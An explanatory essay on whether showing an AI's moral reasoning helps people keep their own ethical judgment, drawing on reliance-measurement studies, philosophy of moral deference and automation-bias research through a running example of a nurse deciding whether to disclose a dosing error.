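# Can an AI's Stated Moral Reasoning Preserve Human Ethical Judgment?

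## What would count as preserving a person's moral judgment?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer moral questions as readily as factual ones. People ask them whether to forgive a friend, report a colleague or move a parent into care. The reply may give only a verdict, such as "you should tell them", or it may include a rationale, meaning the reasons the system displays for the verdict.

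Showing people an AI's reasons seems more respectful than withholding them, because people who see an argument can weigh it, find it weak and decide otherwise. But arguments also persuade, and someone who has just read a fluent one may feel that no more thinking is needed. To find out which happens, researchers need to know what a person with intact moral judgment still does and how an experiment could detect it.

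Take a hospital nurse whose colleague gave a patient twice the prescribed dose of a mild painkiller. The doctor on duty examined the patient and found no harm. Nobody has told the family. The nurse describes all this to a chatbot and asks whether she should tell them. The chatbot could reply in at least four ways:

- with a bare verdict: "You should tell them."
- with a verdict and a one-sided rationale: "You should tell them. The family relies on the ward for an honest account of his care, and if they hear about this later they will wonder what else went unsaid."
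- with a two-sided explanation, which gives the reasons both for and against the chatbot's answer: "You should tell them, because they rely on the ward for an honest account. Against that, the news may frighten them over something that did no harm, and your colleague should have the chance to speak first."
- with questions and no verdict: "Has your colleague reported the error? What would this family want to know? What would you hope for if the mistake had been yours?"

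*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes between the roles people give a chatbot when they ask it something. A nurse who asks "would it be wrong to keep quiet?" wants an Evaluator, which supplies the judgment. If she asks what considerations bear on telling the family, she wants a Deliberator, which lays out perspectives and leaves the judgment to her. The two-sided explanation falls between these roles because it lays out considerations but also gives a judgment.

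A bare verdict also doesn't show which values led to it. "Tell them" could rest on honesty towards the family or on keeping the hospital out of court. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured, but argued from a value the person ranked lower. Another argued from the person's preferred value for the opposite option, and a third matched the person on both the value and the option. Participants most often chose to consult the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite option, picking it in 40% of choices. The study inferred which option people favoured from the questionnaire, not from their actual decisions, so some may have preferred the "opposite"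 option all along. Still, the result suggests that people looking for advice care about the reasons separately from the verdict.

### Where the displayed reasons come from

Many current models generate a long stretch of working text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. In the nurse's case, the trace might cover hospital policy and then the colleague's position, change direction twice, and end with "tell them".

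The nurse will probably never see the raw trace. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the chat products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed users a summary of the trace, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the trace itself. Documentation for software developers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describes much the same practice. OpenAI provides a summary on request and withholds the raw text (*Reasoning models*), and Google provides "thought summaries" (*Gemini thinking*). According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary, no setting returns the raw trace, and the company's recent models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas, but readers can't check this without the trace.

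An after-the-fact explanation is a justification that a model writes once it already has its answer. A reply that opens with "You should tell them" and then argues for that verdict is one example. A model can also write such an explanation for another model's answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used explanations produced this way for answers to hard mathematics and science problems. Participants said that 83% of these explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the raw traces. People's sense that they understand how a model reached its answer is evidently a poor guide to whether they do. Even a raw trace may lack faithfulness, the degree to which a stated rationale reflects what produced the answer.

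### Counting good and bad acceptances

Most research on AI advice uses tasks with a known right answer, and its vocabulary comes from those tasks. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and neglect evidence that contradicts it. Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong or badly supported. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish overreliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a person in a hurry can overrely on a system she doesn't much trust.

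Appropriate reliance means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) counts reliance as appropriate only if the person does this by telling the two apart. Someone who accepts all the advice of a very accurate system will score well, but she is only complying.

A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. An AI gives 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong. A user accepts 40 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. When the designers add a rationale to every answer, she accepts five more right answers and five more wrong ones.

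| | Answer alone | Answer with rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 50 | 40 (80%) | 45 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 50 | 30 (60%) | 35 (70%) |
| Agreement with the AI | 70% | 80% |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 20 points | 20 points |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 60 | 60 |

Agreement has gone up by ten points, but the user is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and her overreliance has grown from 30 cases to 35. A company that tracked only agreement might report that explanations had built confidence in its product.

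The gap between the rates is the simplest measure of discrimination. Another comes from signal detection theory, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies to advice-taking. The theory separates a person's sensitivity, her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, from her criterion, the amount of evidence she requires before accepting an answer. Sensitivity is usually measured as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H and F are the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A step from 80% to 90% is larger on this scale than a step from 60% to 70%, so the sensitivity of the user in the table rises slightly, from about 0.59 to 0.76. If a rationale only lowered her criterion, she would accept roughly 43 right answers and 35 wrong ones. Calculating either measure requires both acceptance rates, which cannot be worked out from agreement alone.

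*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a real case similar to the invented one. Plain-language explanations raised participants' acceptance of correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall score for appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format of the advice. The paper warns against taking this rise as evidence that explanations helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect advice, because the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ measurably between the two.

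A score can rise like this whenever the AI is right more often than wrong. If 80 of 100 answers are right, and a person's acceptance rate rises by ten percentage points for right and wrong answers alike, they accept eight more right answers and two more wrong ones. *Beyond AI advice* finds that a general readiness to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. Accuracy can also stay the same while the person's standards fall. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people who received recommendations were about as accurate as people using a different design, but they required less evidence before deciding.

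Measuring acceptance of right and wrong answers separately can also correct an overly pessimistic reading. Palod and colleagues gave each participant four right and four wrong answers. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones, while those who also saw the raw reasoning trace accepted 75.0% and 54.0%. Acceptance was therefore higher with the trace only for right answers, although the paper describes traces as pushing people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. With 25 people per group, the study is too small to settle the matter.

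Agreement also doesn't show that someone relied on the advice, since a nurse who had already decided to tell the family would agree with the chatbot anyway. Many researchers therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, then measure how many switch or how far their answers move. These measures work for moral questions too, but they show only that the advice changed someone's answer, not whether it should have.

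### When there is no answer key

Filling in the table requires sorting the answers into right and wrong, and nobody can do that for the nurse's question in a way most people would accept. If eighty out of a hundred nurses accept "tell them", whether they have overrelied depends on whether telling the family is right, which is disputed. A researcher could use the majority view of a panel of ethicists as the answer key, but the experiment would then measure how closely nurses follow the panel, and a nurse who disagreed for excellent reasons would be marked wrong.

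Ibrahim and colleagues name ethical judgments among the areas where overreliance is harder to detect for this reason, and possibly more consequential. They suggest looking instead at outcomes, such as whether the person achieved her goal and how she is doing some weeks later. That may suit career advice, but it is a poor test in the nurse's case, because she might sleep better for having kept quiet even if she judged badly. Cheng and colleagues look at how, and how much, people involve an AI in forming their judgments. Looking at this process seems more promising.

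The difficulty has limits. A reader can check much of a reply to a moral question, including whether it describes hospital policy correctly and whether it contradicts itself. Some verdicts are also beyond reasonable dispute. For example, advice to falsify the patient's chart would be wrong.

But even a perfect answer key would not show whether a person had exercised judgment. Suppose that telling the family is right, and that the nurse accepts the AI's verdict after two seconds. By the table, this is appropriate reliance, yet she has rubber-stamped the verdict, approving it without weighing the case or the reasons. A measure of preserved judgment has to distinguish her from a nurse who weighed both and agreed.

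### Four tests of judgment

An experimenter can test whether a person responds to the quality of an argument by keeping the verdict fixed and changing the reasons. Half the nurses read that they should tell the family because it relies on the ward for an honest account. The other half read that they should tell the family because its members have been friendly to the staff. If both groups accept the verdict equally often, the content of the argument made no difference. The measure is again the difference between two acceptance rates, but it now compares good and bad arguments instead of right and wrong verdicts. Somebody still has to grade the arguments, but people who disagree about disclosure can agree that friendliness is a poor reason for it. One experiment on trolley dilemmas ran a partial version of this test by comparing argued advice with a bare verdict.

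One test is whether the nurse notices flaws in the chatbot's reasoning. The experimenter plants a flaw, such as a claim that hospital policy exempts harmless errors from disclosure, when the policy on the nurse's desk requires staff to disclose them. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend planting such errors and recording whether people try to verify what they read. Noticing a flaw is different from rejecting the verdict, because the nurse may spot the false claim and still conclude on other grounds that the chatbot is right.

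One test is whether the nurse can give reasons of her own. After she closes the chat, she writes down why she decided as she did. The researchers then look for considerations that the AI's reply didn't contain, such as the fact that the patient's daughter has asked about every dose since he was admitted. They have to compare the two texts closely, because people can restate someone else's argument in new words and believe it is their own.

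One test is whether the nurse can judge later cases unaided. Some weeks later, she gets a related case without the chatbot. For the test to be useful, the new case must differ in a way that matters. This time, the patient is alert and has asked the staff not to discuss his care with his family. A nurse who remembers only the earlier verdict will say "tell them" again. The test is slow and expensive, and it needs a comparison group that never had the AI's help. Of the four tests, only this one could reveal moral deskilling, the loss of the ability to judge moral cases through lack of practice.

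The nurse can accept the chatbot's verdict and do well on every test, or reject it out of irritation and do badly, because the tests don't measure agreement with the chatbot.

### Two hypotheses about displayed reasons

The scrutiny hypothesis holds that stated reasons prompt people to examine a verdict. A bare verdict gives the nurse little to check, but she can ask whether a stated reason is false, irrelevant or outweighed by something she knows about this family. The reassurance hypothesis holds that reasons make a verdict look already scrutinised. Palod and colleagues similarly speculate that because reasoning traces resemble the step-by-step work of a human expert, readers infer that the answer must be correct.

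The two hypotheses predict different results when researchers compare people who saw a rationale with people who saw the same verdict bare.

| Test | If reasons invite scrutiny | If reasons make a verdict look already scrutinised |
|---|---|---|
| Response to argument quality | Good arguments raise acceptance; bad ones lower it | Good and bad arguments raise acceptance about equally |
| Noticing flaws | Readers catch planted errors and discount the argument | Most readers miss them, and a flawed rationale persuades as well as a sound one |
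| Own reasons | People add considerations and objections that the display lacked | People offer fewer reasons, mostly echoes of the display |
| Later unaided cases | People reason better, and adapt when the facts change | People reason no better or worse, and carry the old verdict over |

Each hypothesis could be true of different readers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes, citing earlier work, that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. It also proposes that explanations allow more critical examination when the reader has little trust in the system. Park and colleagues cite evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less once they agree with its conclusion. If so, a nurse who trusts the chatbot and already meant to tell the family is the reader least likely to notice a bad argument for telling them.

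## Is something lost when a person takes a moral answer from someone else?

Suppose the chatbot were always right about moral questions, and the nurse knew it. She could ask, read "tell them", and do the right thing by telling the family. Robert Howell imagined a search engine for ethics that works like this in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014). Many philosophers feel that something would still be missing, but they disagree about what. They are debating moral deference, which means adopting a moral belief because someone else holds it rather than because one sees the reasons for it. If nothing is lost through deference itself, a person's own moral judgment is worth preserving only as a protection against bad advice.

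### What understanding adds to a right answer

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) contrasts relying on others for facts with relying on them for moral answers. If you are wondering whether to eat meat, nobody minds if you take a friend's word that animals can suffer, but it seems odd to take her word that eating them is wrong and think no further about it. Similarly, the nurse can trust a pharmacist about what a double dose does to a patient, but many people would hesitate if she let the pharmacist decide whether to tell the family.

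One explanation for why people refuse to defer on moral questions is that reliable moral advisers are hard to identify. Hills finds this insufficient, because moral disagreement casts as much doubt on a person's own judgment as on her adviser's. And people who refuse to defer usually feel that they ought to think the question through themselves, whoever the adviser is. Hills thinks they refuse because they want moral understanding, which testimony seldom provides.

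On her account, understanding why a moral claim is true consists largely of abilities. Take the claim that the nurse should tell the family, and the reason that they rely on the ward for an honest account. If she understands why she should tell them, she can usually:

- follow someone else's explanation of why she should;
- explain it in her own words;
- conclude that she should tell them, given that they rely on the ward for an honest account;
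- draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the facts differ, for example when the patient has asked the staff to keep his care private;
- give the right reason when she has only the conclusion;
- give the right reason in the similar case when she has only that conclusion.

An experimenter can test several of these abilities by asking the nurse for her own reasons or giving her a new case some weeks later. But Hills adds that people can understand why something is true only if it is true, and such tests can't check that condition on a disputed question. If the chatbot's verdict is wrong, a nurse who can restate and extend its argument perfectly still doesn't understand why she should follow the verdict.

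Hills also distinguishes understanding from knowing the reason. A nurse could remember the chatbot's reason correctly and still not know what to do when the facts change. Understanding is more like a skill, such as swimming, that people learn through practice. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Paulina Sliwa argues instead that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list leaves out what people learn from first-hand experience. A nurse whose mother's doctors once concealed an error may see something in this case that no explanation would have taught her.

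Understanding also affects what a person deserves credit for. Kant held that a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of self-interest does the right thing, but that his action has no moral worth. Hills describes another shopkeeper who means well but gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. On her view his action also lacks moral worth, because the reasons that make honesty right played no part in his choice.

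Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, gives a similar explanation in *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference* (2026). She argues that someone who purely defers can't do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. She also sees a puzzle for moral realists, who believe that moral facts exist just as geographical facts do. If they are right, some people presumably know more moral facts than others, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than consulting an atlas. Timothy Williamson has argued that the sense of strangeness is only a parochial taste for autonomy. McGrath rejects this and tests her explanation on cases involving artificial moral advisers.

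Howell thinks that taking moral answers from others damages a person's character. Someone who is told that she should help the needy may feel no urge to help them, and the belief may not connect with her other beliefs. Hills replies that moral beliefs formed in other ways can be just as isolated, and that the feelings and connections can come later. For example, a nurse who tells the family because the chatbot said so may understand why it mattered after seeing their reaction.

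### The case for deferring

If the nurse chooses badly, the family will suffer much of the harm. Enoch (2014), in *A Defense of Moral Deference*, argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal. Suppose the nurse gets questions like this right seven times in ten, and knows that a certain adviser gets them right nine times in ten. If she follows her own view instead of the adviser's, her risk of wronging someone rises from 10% to 30%. Enoch concludes that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable, and sometimes morally required.

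Enoch still thinks there is something fishy about taking a moral answer from someone else. His explanation is that moral judgments go with emotions, which should be about the particular things that are good or bad. A good nurse cares that the family is uninformed, and not only about doing whatever turns out to be right. Enoch also observes that people are uneasy about opaque evidence of any kind in moral matters. Displayed reasons might ease that discomfort because they make the evidence less opaque, or at least make it look so.

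Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) points out how ordinary moral deference is. An engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money. A journalist can't decide whether hiding a dangerous assignment from her family would amount to lying. They each ask a friend whose judgment they trust and go by the answer, and nobody finds this disturbing. Sliwa gives two good reasons to defer, which are that one's own judgment may be biased and that someone else may be better at drawing the relevant distinction.

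The nurse has reason to worry about bias because she works beside the person who made the mistake. Sliwa argues that in such cases, once an impartial friend has answered, further reflection may only allow bias to affect the person's judgment again. The nurse could keep thinking until she found an excuse to protect her colleague. Sliwa's argument is awkward for anyone who wants to keep people deliberating.

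Sliwa traces the disturbing examples of moral deference to other faults. In one, a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child, and we are disturbed that he needs to ask. In another, a woman consults her mother on every hard decision so that she can blame her afterwards. In a third, Eleanor accepts on a friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Thoughtful people disagree about meat, so another friend, just as reliable in general, might have told her the opposite. Lewis (2020) replies that such explanations, even taken together, don't account for every troubling case.

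Sliwa's defence does not cover everything people ask chatbots. By her own argument, it does not support trusting a single adviser on a controversial question. It also requires some reason to think the adviser reliable on the particular question. A chatbot has no friend on the ward to protect, but it has only the nurse's description to rely on, so any bias in that description can carry over into the chatbot's advice.

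The two sides have also moved closer than their slogans suggest. In 2009 Hills called it unacceptable for mature adults to refuse to think about moral questions for themselves. By 2013 she called trust in moral testimony typically less than ideal but not always unacceptable, and she allowed that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Howell accepts that people might almost always have to defer when learning the answer for themselves would be too burdensome, but he thinks it would still have been better to know it without deferring. The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) adds that even if testimony gives only knowledge, people don't gain understanding by ignoring it. So the nurse may be right to defer but still lack something worth having.

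### Can a person defer about the reasons too?

Most of this literature is about testimony without reasons, the equivalent of a bare verdict. A rationale gives the nurse an argument to assess, but the nurse can still take the reasons on trust. Sliwa points out that when a speaker says an action is wrong because it is cruel, the listener can believe both the verdict and the reason on the speaker's word. She uses this to defend testimony, since it shows that testimony can pass on reasons.

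The nurse might read the chatbot's rationale and tell her colleague, "We have to tell them, because they rely on us for an honest account." Her colleague might then ask why that reason applies to a mistake that did no harm. If the nurse can only answer that the chatbot said so, she has taken the reason on trust along with the verdict.

The same moral answer can give one reader more understanding than another, depending on what each already believes. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* (Boyd, 2020) describes Sascha, who thinks it wrong to eat intelligent creatures and can say why. He orders cuttlefish, and his sister tells him that they are really smart. Sascha now understands why he shouldn't eat them, because the new fact fits into reasoning he already had. Boyd calls testimony "cooperative" when the listener's existing beliefs contribute significantly to explaining and justifying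 the new one. When they contribute little, he calls it predominantly deferential.

On his account, a listener can come to understand why *p* is true from a speaker's words if the speaker says that *p* is true because of *q*, the listener already grasps why some closely related claim is true, and the listener trusts the speaker. Suppose that last year the nurse thought a patient should be able to believe what the staff told him about his treatment, so she told him that his tablets had come late. When she reads that this family relies on the ward for an honest account, the sentence extends something she already understands.

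Boyd doesn't require the listener to reason it out, and says that students sometimes "just get it". So the nurse might understand a good reason within seconds, without weighing anything that counts against it. A rationale could therefore help someone understand a reason without helping them deliberate about the decision.

Even cooperative testimony depends on trust. Boyd describes a girl who knows why she shouldn't hit her sister and learns from her mother that hitting her brother is just as wrong. If she stopped trusting her mother, he says, she would lose this new understanding. Someone who has followed an argument for herself can keep her understanding even if she stops trusting its source. Suppose the nurse discovers that the chatbot gives bad moral advice half the time. If she took its reason on trust, she no longer has grounds for telling the family, but if she followed the argument,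 she can still see that the family depends on the ward for the truth and that this counts in favour of telling them. She would have to look up anything the chatbot told her about hospital policy, but taking facts on trust didn't seem odd in the first place.

Hills (2019), in a later paper also called *Moral testimony*, draws a related distinction between teaching by transmission, which gives the learner second-hand knowledge, and teaching by propagation, which gives her first-hand knowledge. A rationale can work either way, depending on what its reader already believes and how she uses it.

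### An adviser that applies your values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, proposed software that would help people live up to their own principles. Someone who cares about the environment may not know which bin will get her cup recycled, and someone who cares about animals has no time to investigate every box of eggs. The software would gather the facts, apply the values its user had given it and recommend an action. If users couldn't state their values, it would infer them from answers to a set of questions. Its advice would take the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this".

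Giubilini and Savulescu argue that this respects autonomy, because the values remain the user's. The nurse tells the advisor that honesty matters more to her than loyalty to colleagues, and it replies that she should therefore tell the family. But to reach that answer, the advisor had to judge for her whether silence about a harmless error is dishonest. Sliwa's journalist needed a friend's help with that kind of question.

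Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that users of such an advisor wouldn't need to understand how its recommendations follow from their values. If the machine broke down, they might judge little better than before they had it. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, quoted in *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026), similarly says of other uses of AI that it is easier to act as if one had some special intelligence than to be truly enhanced.

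Another objection is that the advisor would leave bad values unchallenged. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues warn in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) that the advisor could become an echo chamber for its user's moral views. Giubilini and Savulescu foresaw part of this problem and proposed "moral filters", set with the help of experts, to stop the advisor from recommending, for example, theft or killing. As Galatolo and colleagues reply, deciding what to filter out already means taking a position on right and wrong.

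Giubilini and Savulescu also expect the advisor to unsettle people. A committed utilitarian, told to give away half her income, might settle on a third, or decide that utilitarianism is too demanding. Philosophers call this mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgments reflective equilibrium. But it depends on the user finding the advice hard to accept, and a nurse who gets the answer she expected isn't prompted to reconsider her views. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), Giubilini and colleagues concede that many earlier proposals overlooked how often people's values change and how many values people have never put into words.

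### An assistant that asks questions

Lara and Deckers would prefer an assistant that questions its user, as Socrates questioned his companions. The user gives the first answer, the assistant tests her reasoning, and she makes the final decision.

Suppose the nurse begins with "It did no harm, so there's nothing to tell." The assistant could check whether one examination is enough to rule out harm, and ask whether she counts a loss of trust as harm. It could ask if she would accept the same silence about her own father, and tell her ethicists' views and the law on disclosure. It could mention that she has been on shift for eleven hours. Once she had decided, it could help her plan the conversation. These correspond to the six functions Lara and Deckers list: empirical support, conceptual clarity, logic, ethical plausibility, awareness of personal limitations and help with carrying out the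 decision.

Assistants that question users about moral problems had a precedent in teaching software about Dax Cowart, a badly burned man who insisted on his right to stop treatment. The program showed interviews with Cowart, his doctor and his mother, and paused to ask users whether the doctors should respect his wish. Researchers have since tested such assistants built on language models.

Galatolo and colleagues complain that Lara and Deckers never say what patterns of reasoning the assistant should follow. Telling it to be logical and consistent doesn't settle which considerations it should raise or when it should stop. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement When We Could have a Socrates?*, Lara (2021) develops the proposal into SocrAI, a conversational bot that continuously questions users about the facts, concepts, logic and ethics behind their beliefs. This version still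 describes standards for reasoning more than a method of reasoning.

Galatolo and colleagues propose a procedure in which the model first derives a rule for a given situation from an abstract value. For the nurse, honesty might yield "tell relatives about dosing errors, even harmless ones". The model then works out the likely consequences of each available action and checks them against the rule. When the researchers tested openly available models in 2025, the results varied widely, and the models had particular trouble with abductive reasoning, or inferring the best explanation for something.

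An assistant that asks questions may also be less neutral than it looks. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, note that the check on ethical plausibility brings in moral content that appears to be neutral information. The choice of question can also steer people. "What would you hope for if the mistake had been yours?" directs the nurse's sympathy towards her colleague, while "What would this family want to know?" directs it towards the family. Sliwa's worry about bias applies too, since several more rounds of conversation give a nurse who is looking for an excuse more chances to find one.

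### Losing the skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor warns of a more gradual danger she calls moral deskilling. She borrows the idea from studies of industrial work, where machines took over tasks that had kept craftsmen skilled. She argues that moral judgment is also a skill, which people build through practice and need in order to develop practical wisdom and good character. If machines take over the practice, the skill may weaken or never form. Lara and Deckers use her argument against systems that make moral decisions for people, because people would become less confident in making their own.

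This objection concerns habits, unlike the one about moral worth. A nurse who defers once on a hard question loses very little, but if she defers every week for ten years, she may lose the ability to tell which facts about a case matter. Whether something similar happens to people who use chatbots is an empirical question.

One reason to doubt that anything is lost is that people have always taken moral guidance from priests, scriptures, professional codes and wise relatives. Giubilini and Savulescu say that everyone relies on people they regard as moral experts, and Boyd remarks that we are not hermits who derive our morality from first principles. Erich Matthew Jones goes further, defending the view that testimony is the only foundational source of justification for moral beliefs. If he is right, even the judgments people think of as their own rest on what others told them.

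This reply shows that some reliance on others is compatible with having moral skills, but not that heavy reliance is. People can rarely consult a priest or a grandmother about every decision, so they still get plenty of practice, whereas a chatbot is always available. How people use advice also matters. Sliwa compares moral judgment to reading X-rays, which junior doctors learn partly by asking more experienced colleagues about difficult images. They learn most if they study the image before they ask. Lara and Deckers want the user to answer first, which would preserve that step, and Vallor herself allows that technology could build moral skills as well as erode them.

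### What a displayed rationale would have to do

Few of these philosophers discuss an AI's displayed reasons directly, but each position implies a different job for them.

| Position | What the rationale must do for the nurse |
|---|---|
| Hills and McGrath | Enable her to act for the reasons that make telling the family right; for Hills, also to explain them and apply them to new cases |
| Boyd | Connect with something she already understands |
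| Enoch | Lower her risk of wronging the family, and direct her concern towards them |
| Sliwa | Help her judge whether the chatbot is reliable on this question |
| Giubilini and Savulescu | Show how the advice follows from her values, so that she can revise either |
| Lara and Deckers | Test the answer she has already given, and leave the decision to her |
| Vallor | Leave her enough of the work to keep her in practice |

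These demands can conflict. Suppose the nurse reads a sound rationale, sees that the chatbot has understood the question, and follows its verdict without thinking further. For Sliwa, this may be what someone with a biased view of her colleague should do. Lara and Deckers would say the rationale had failed, because the nurse did none of the reasoning herself. But Sliwa's conclusion holds only if the nurse has good grounds to trust the chatbot on this question, and a well-written rationale can make her feel that she has them when she doesn't.

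## Why do people accept a machine's advice without checking it?

Psychologists began studying automation bias in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, as computers took over tasks such as calculating fuel use and diagnosing faults. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) traced the bias to pilots' use of automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking about it. The shortcut leads to two kinds of error. A pilot makes a commission error when she acts on wrong advice, for example by shutting down a healthy engine because the computer reported a fire in it. She makes an omission error when she misses a problem that the computer didn't flag, even though her other instruments showed it.

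The nurse could make both errors with a chatbot. She makes a commission error if she keeps quiet because she believes its false claim that hospital policy exempts harmless mistakes from disclosure. She makes an omission error if she never asks whether the patient wants his relatives to know because the chatbot's reply discussed only the family.

Aviation Today (2000) reported on a flight simulator experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Half of the 80 student volunteers flew with an automated aid and half with instruments alone. When the aid failed, the students using it did far worse than those with only instruments. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* likewise compares people facing the same events with and without an aid. It attributes omission errors, in which people miss events the aid fails to flag, to the aid and not to a general tendency to be complacent.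 The aid modestly improved performance on events where it worked, so an airline that looked only at average performance could miss the new errors.

Professional pilots made these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but this finding came from a later analysis, and those pilots may have been more careful in general. Pilots in the study also tended to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had never appeared. If nurses do the same, their later accounts of what they checked won't be reliable.

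### Attention is limited

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) explains much of this through attention. It reviews experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. People became complacent when they were doing several tasks at once and their manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. For example, a pilot who is steering by hand while a computer monitors the engines will look at the engine gauges less often. This usually helps her fly better, but when the computer misses a fault, she misses it too. Experts became complacent as well as novices, and simple practice didn't prevent it.

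They treat attention as central to automation bias too. A person may not look at the evidence against the advice, or may look at it without taking it in. A longer rationale therefore probably wouldn't help a busy reader. If the nurse is reading the chatbot's reply between two patients, she has no extra time to examine three more paragraphs.

Similar errors occur in medicine. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of electrocardiograms in which a computer had wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

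### Does expertise protect people?

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on whether the suggestion was correct (reviewed in Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*).

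| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, but they still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong. The researchers simulated the AI and chose its suggestions so that they could plant errors. The experiment therefore shows how radiologists respond to wrong advice they believe comes from an AI, but not how often a real system would mislead them. Right suggestions may also have helped the radiologists. If so, the drop between the columns overstates the harm done by wrong ones.

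*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. The very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. The study had too few readers to show that experts are immune to this bias, but it suggests that expertise helps more on some tasks than others. Experts may have done well here because they can check a marked spot on a scan with very little effort.

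### When is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. People weigh the benefits of checking against its costs, often without being aware of it, and accept the advice when checking doesn't seem worthwhile. They give this account in words. In symbols, a person checks when

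*p* × *d* × *V* > *c*

Here *p* is how likely she thinks the advice is to be wrong, *d* is the chance that checking would reveal an error and lead her to the right answer, *V* is how much a right answer is worth to her, and *c* is the effort of checking, in the same units as *V*.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account on 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route carefully could catch the mistake.

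Suppose a participant thinks the AI is wrong one time in five, expects to catch nine errors in ten, and earns 50 cents for a right answer. Her expected gain from checking is 0.2 × 0.9 × 50, or 9 cents. She will check if the effort feels like less than 9 cents' worth of work. The costs in this table are invented:

| What the participant sees | Effort of checking | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze, exit only | 2 cents | Yes |
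| Small maze, highlighted route | 1 cent | Yes |
| Large maze, exit only | 15 cents | No |
| Large maze, route written out in words | 14 cents | No |
| Large maze, highlighted route | 3 cents | Yes |

The results fit this pattern. Highlighted routes made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but they reduced overreliance in large ones. With written directions, such as "left, up, right", participants accepted wrong exits about as often as they did with no explanation. In another version, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

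Participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when a right answer earned them 50 cents rather than one. But highlighted routes also helped in experiments that paid no bonus, so *V* must include more than money. Some people presumably want to get the answer right even without a bonus.

### What a rationale changes

A rationale can make an answer easier to check. If that is its only effect, it will affect only people who would have found checking too much effort without it but now find it worthwhile. In the example, these are people for whom the effort of checking falls from the equivalent of more than 9 cents to less than 9 cents. People who would have checked the bare answer anyway don't need the rationale, and a rationale that is nearly as hard to check as the original question won't lead anyone else to start checking.

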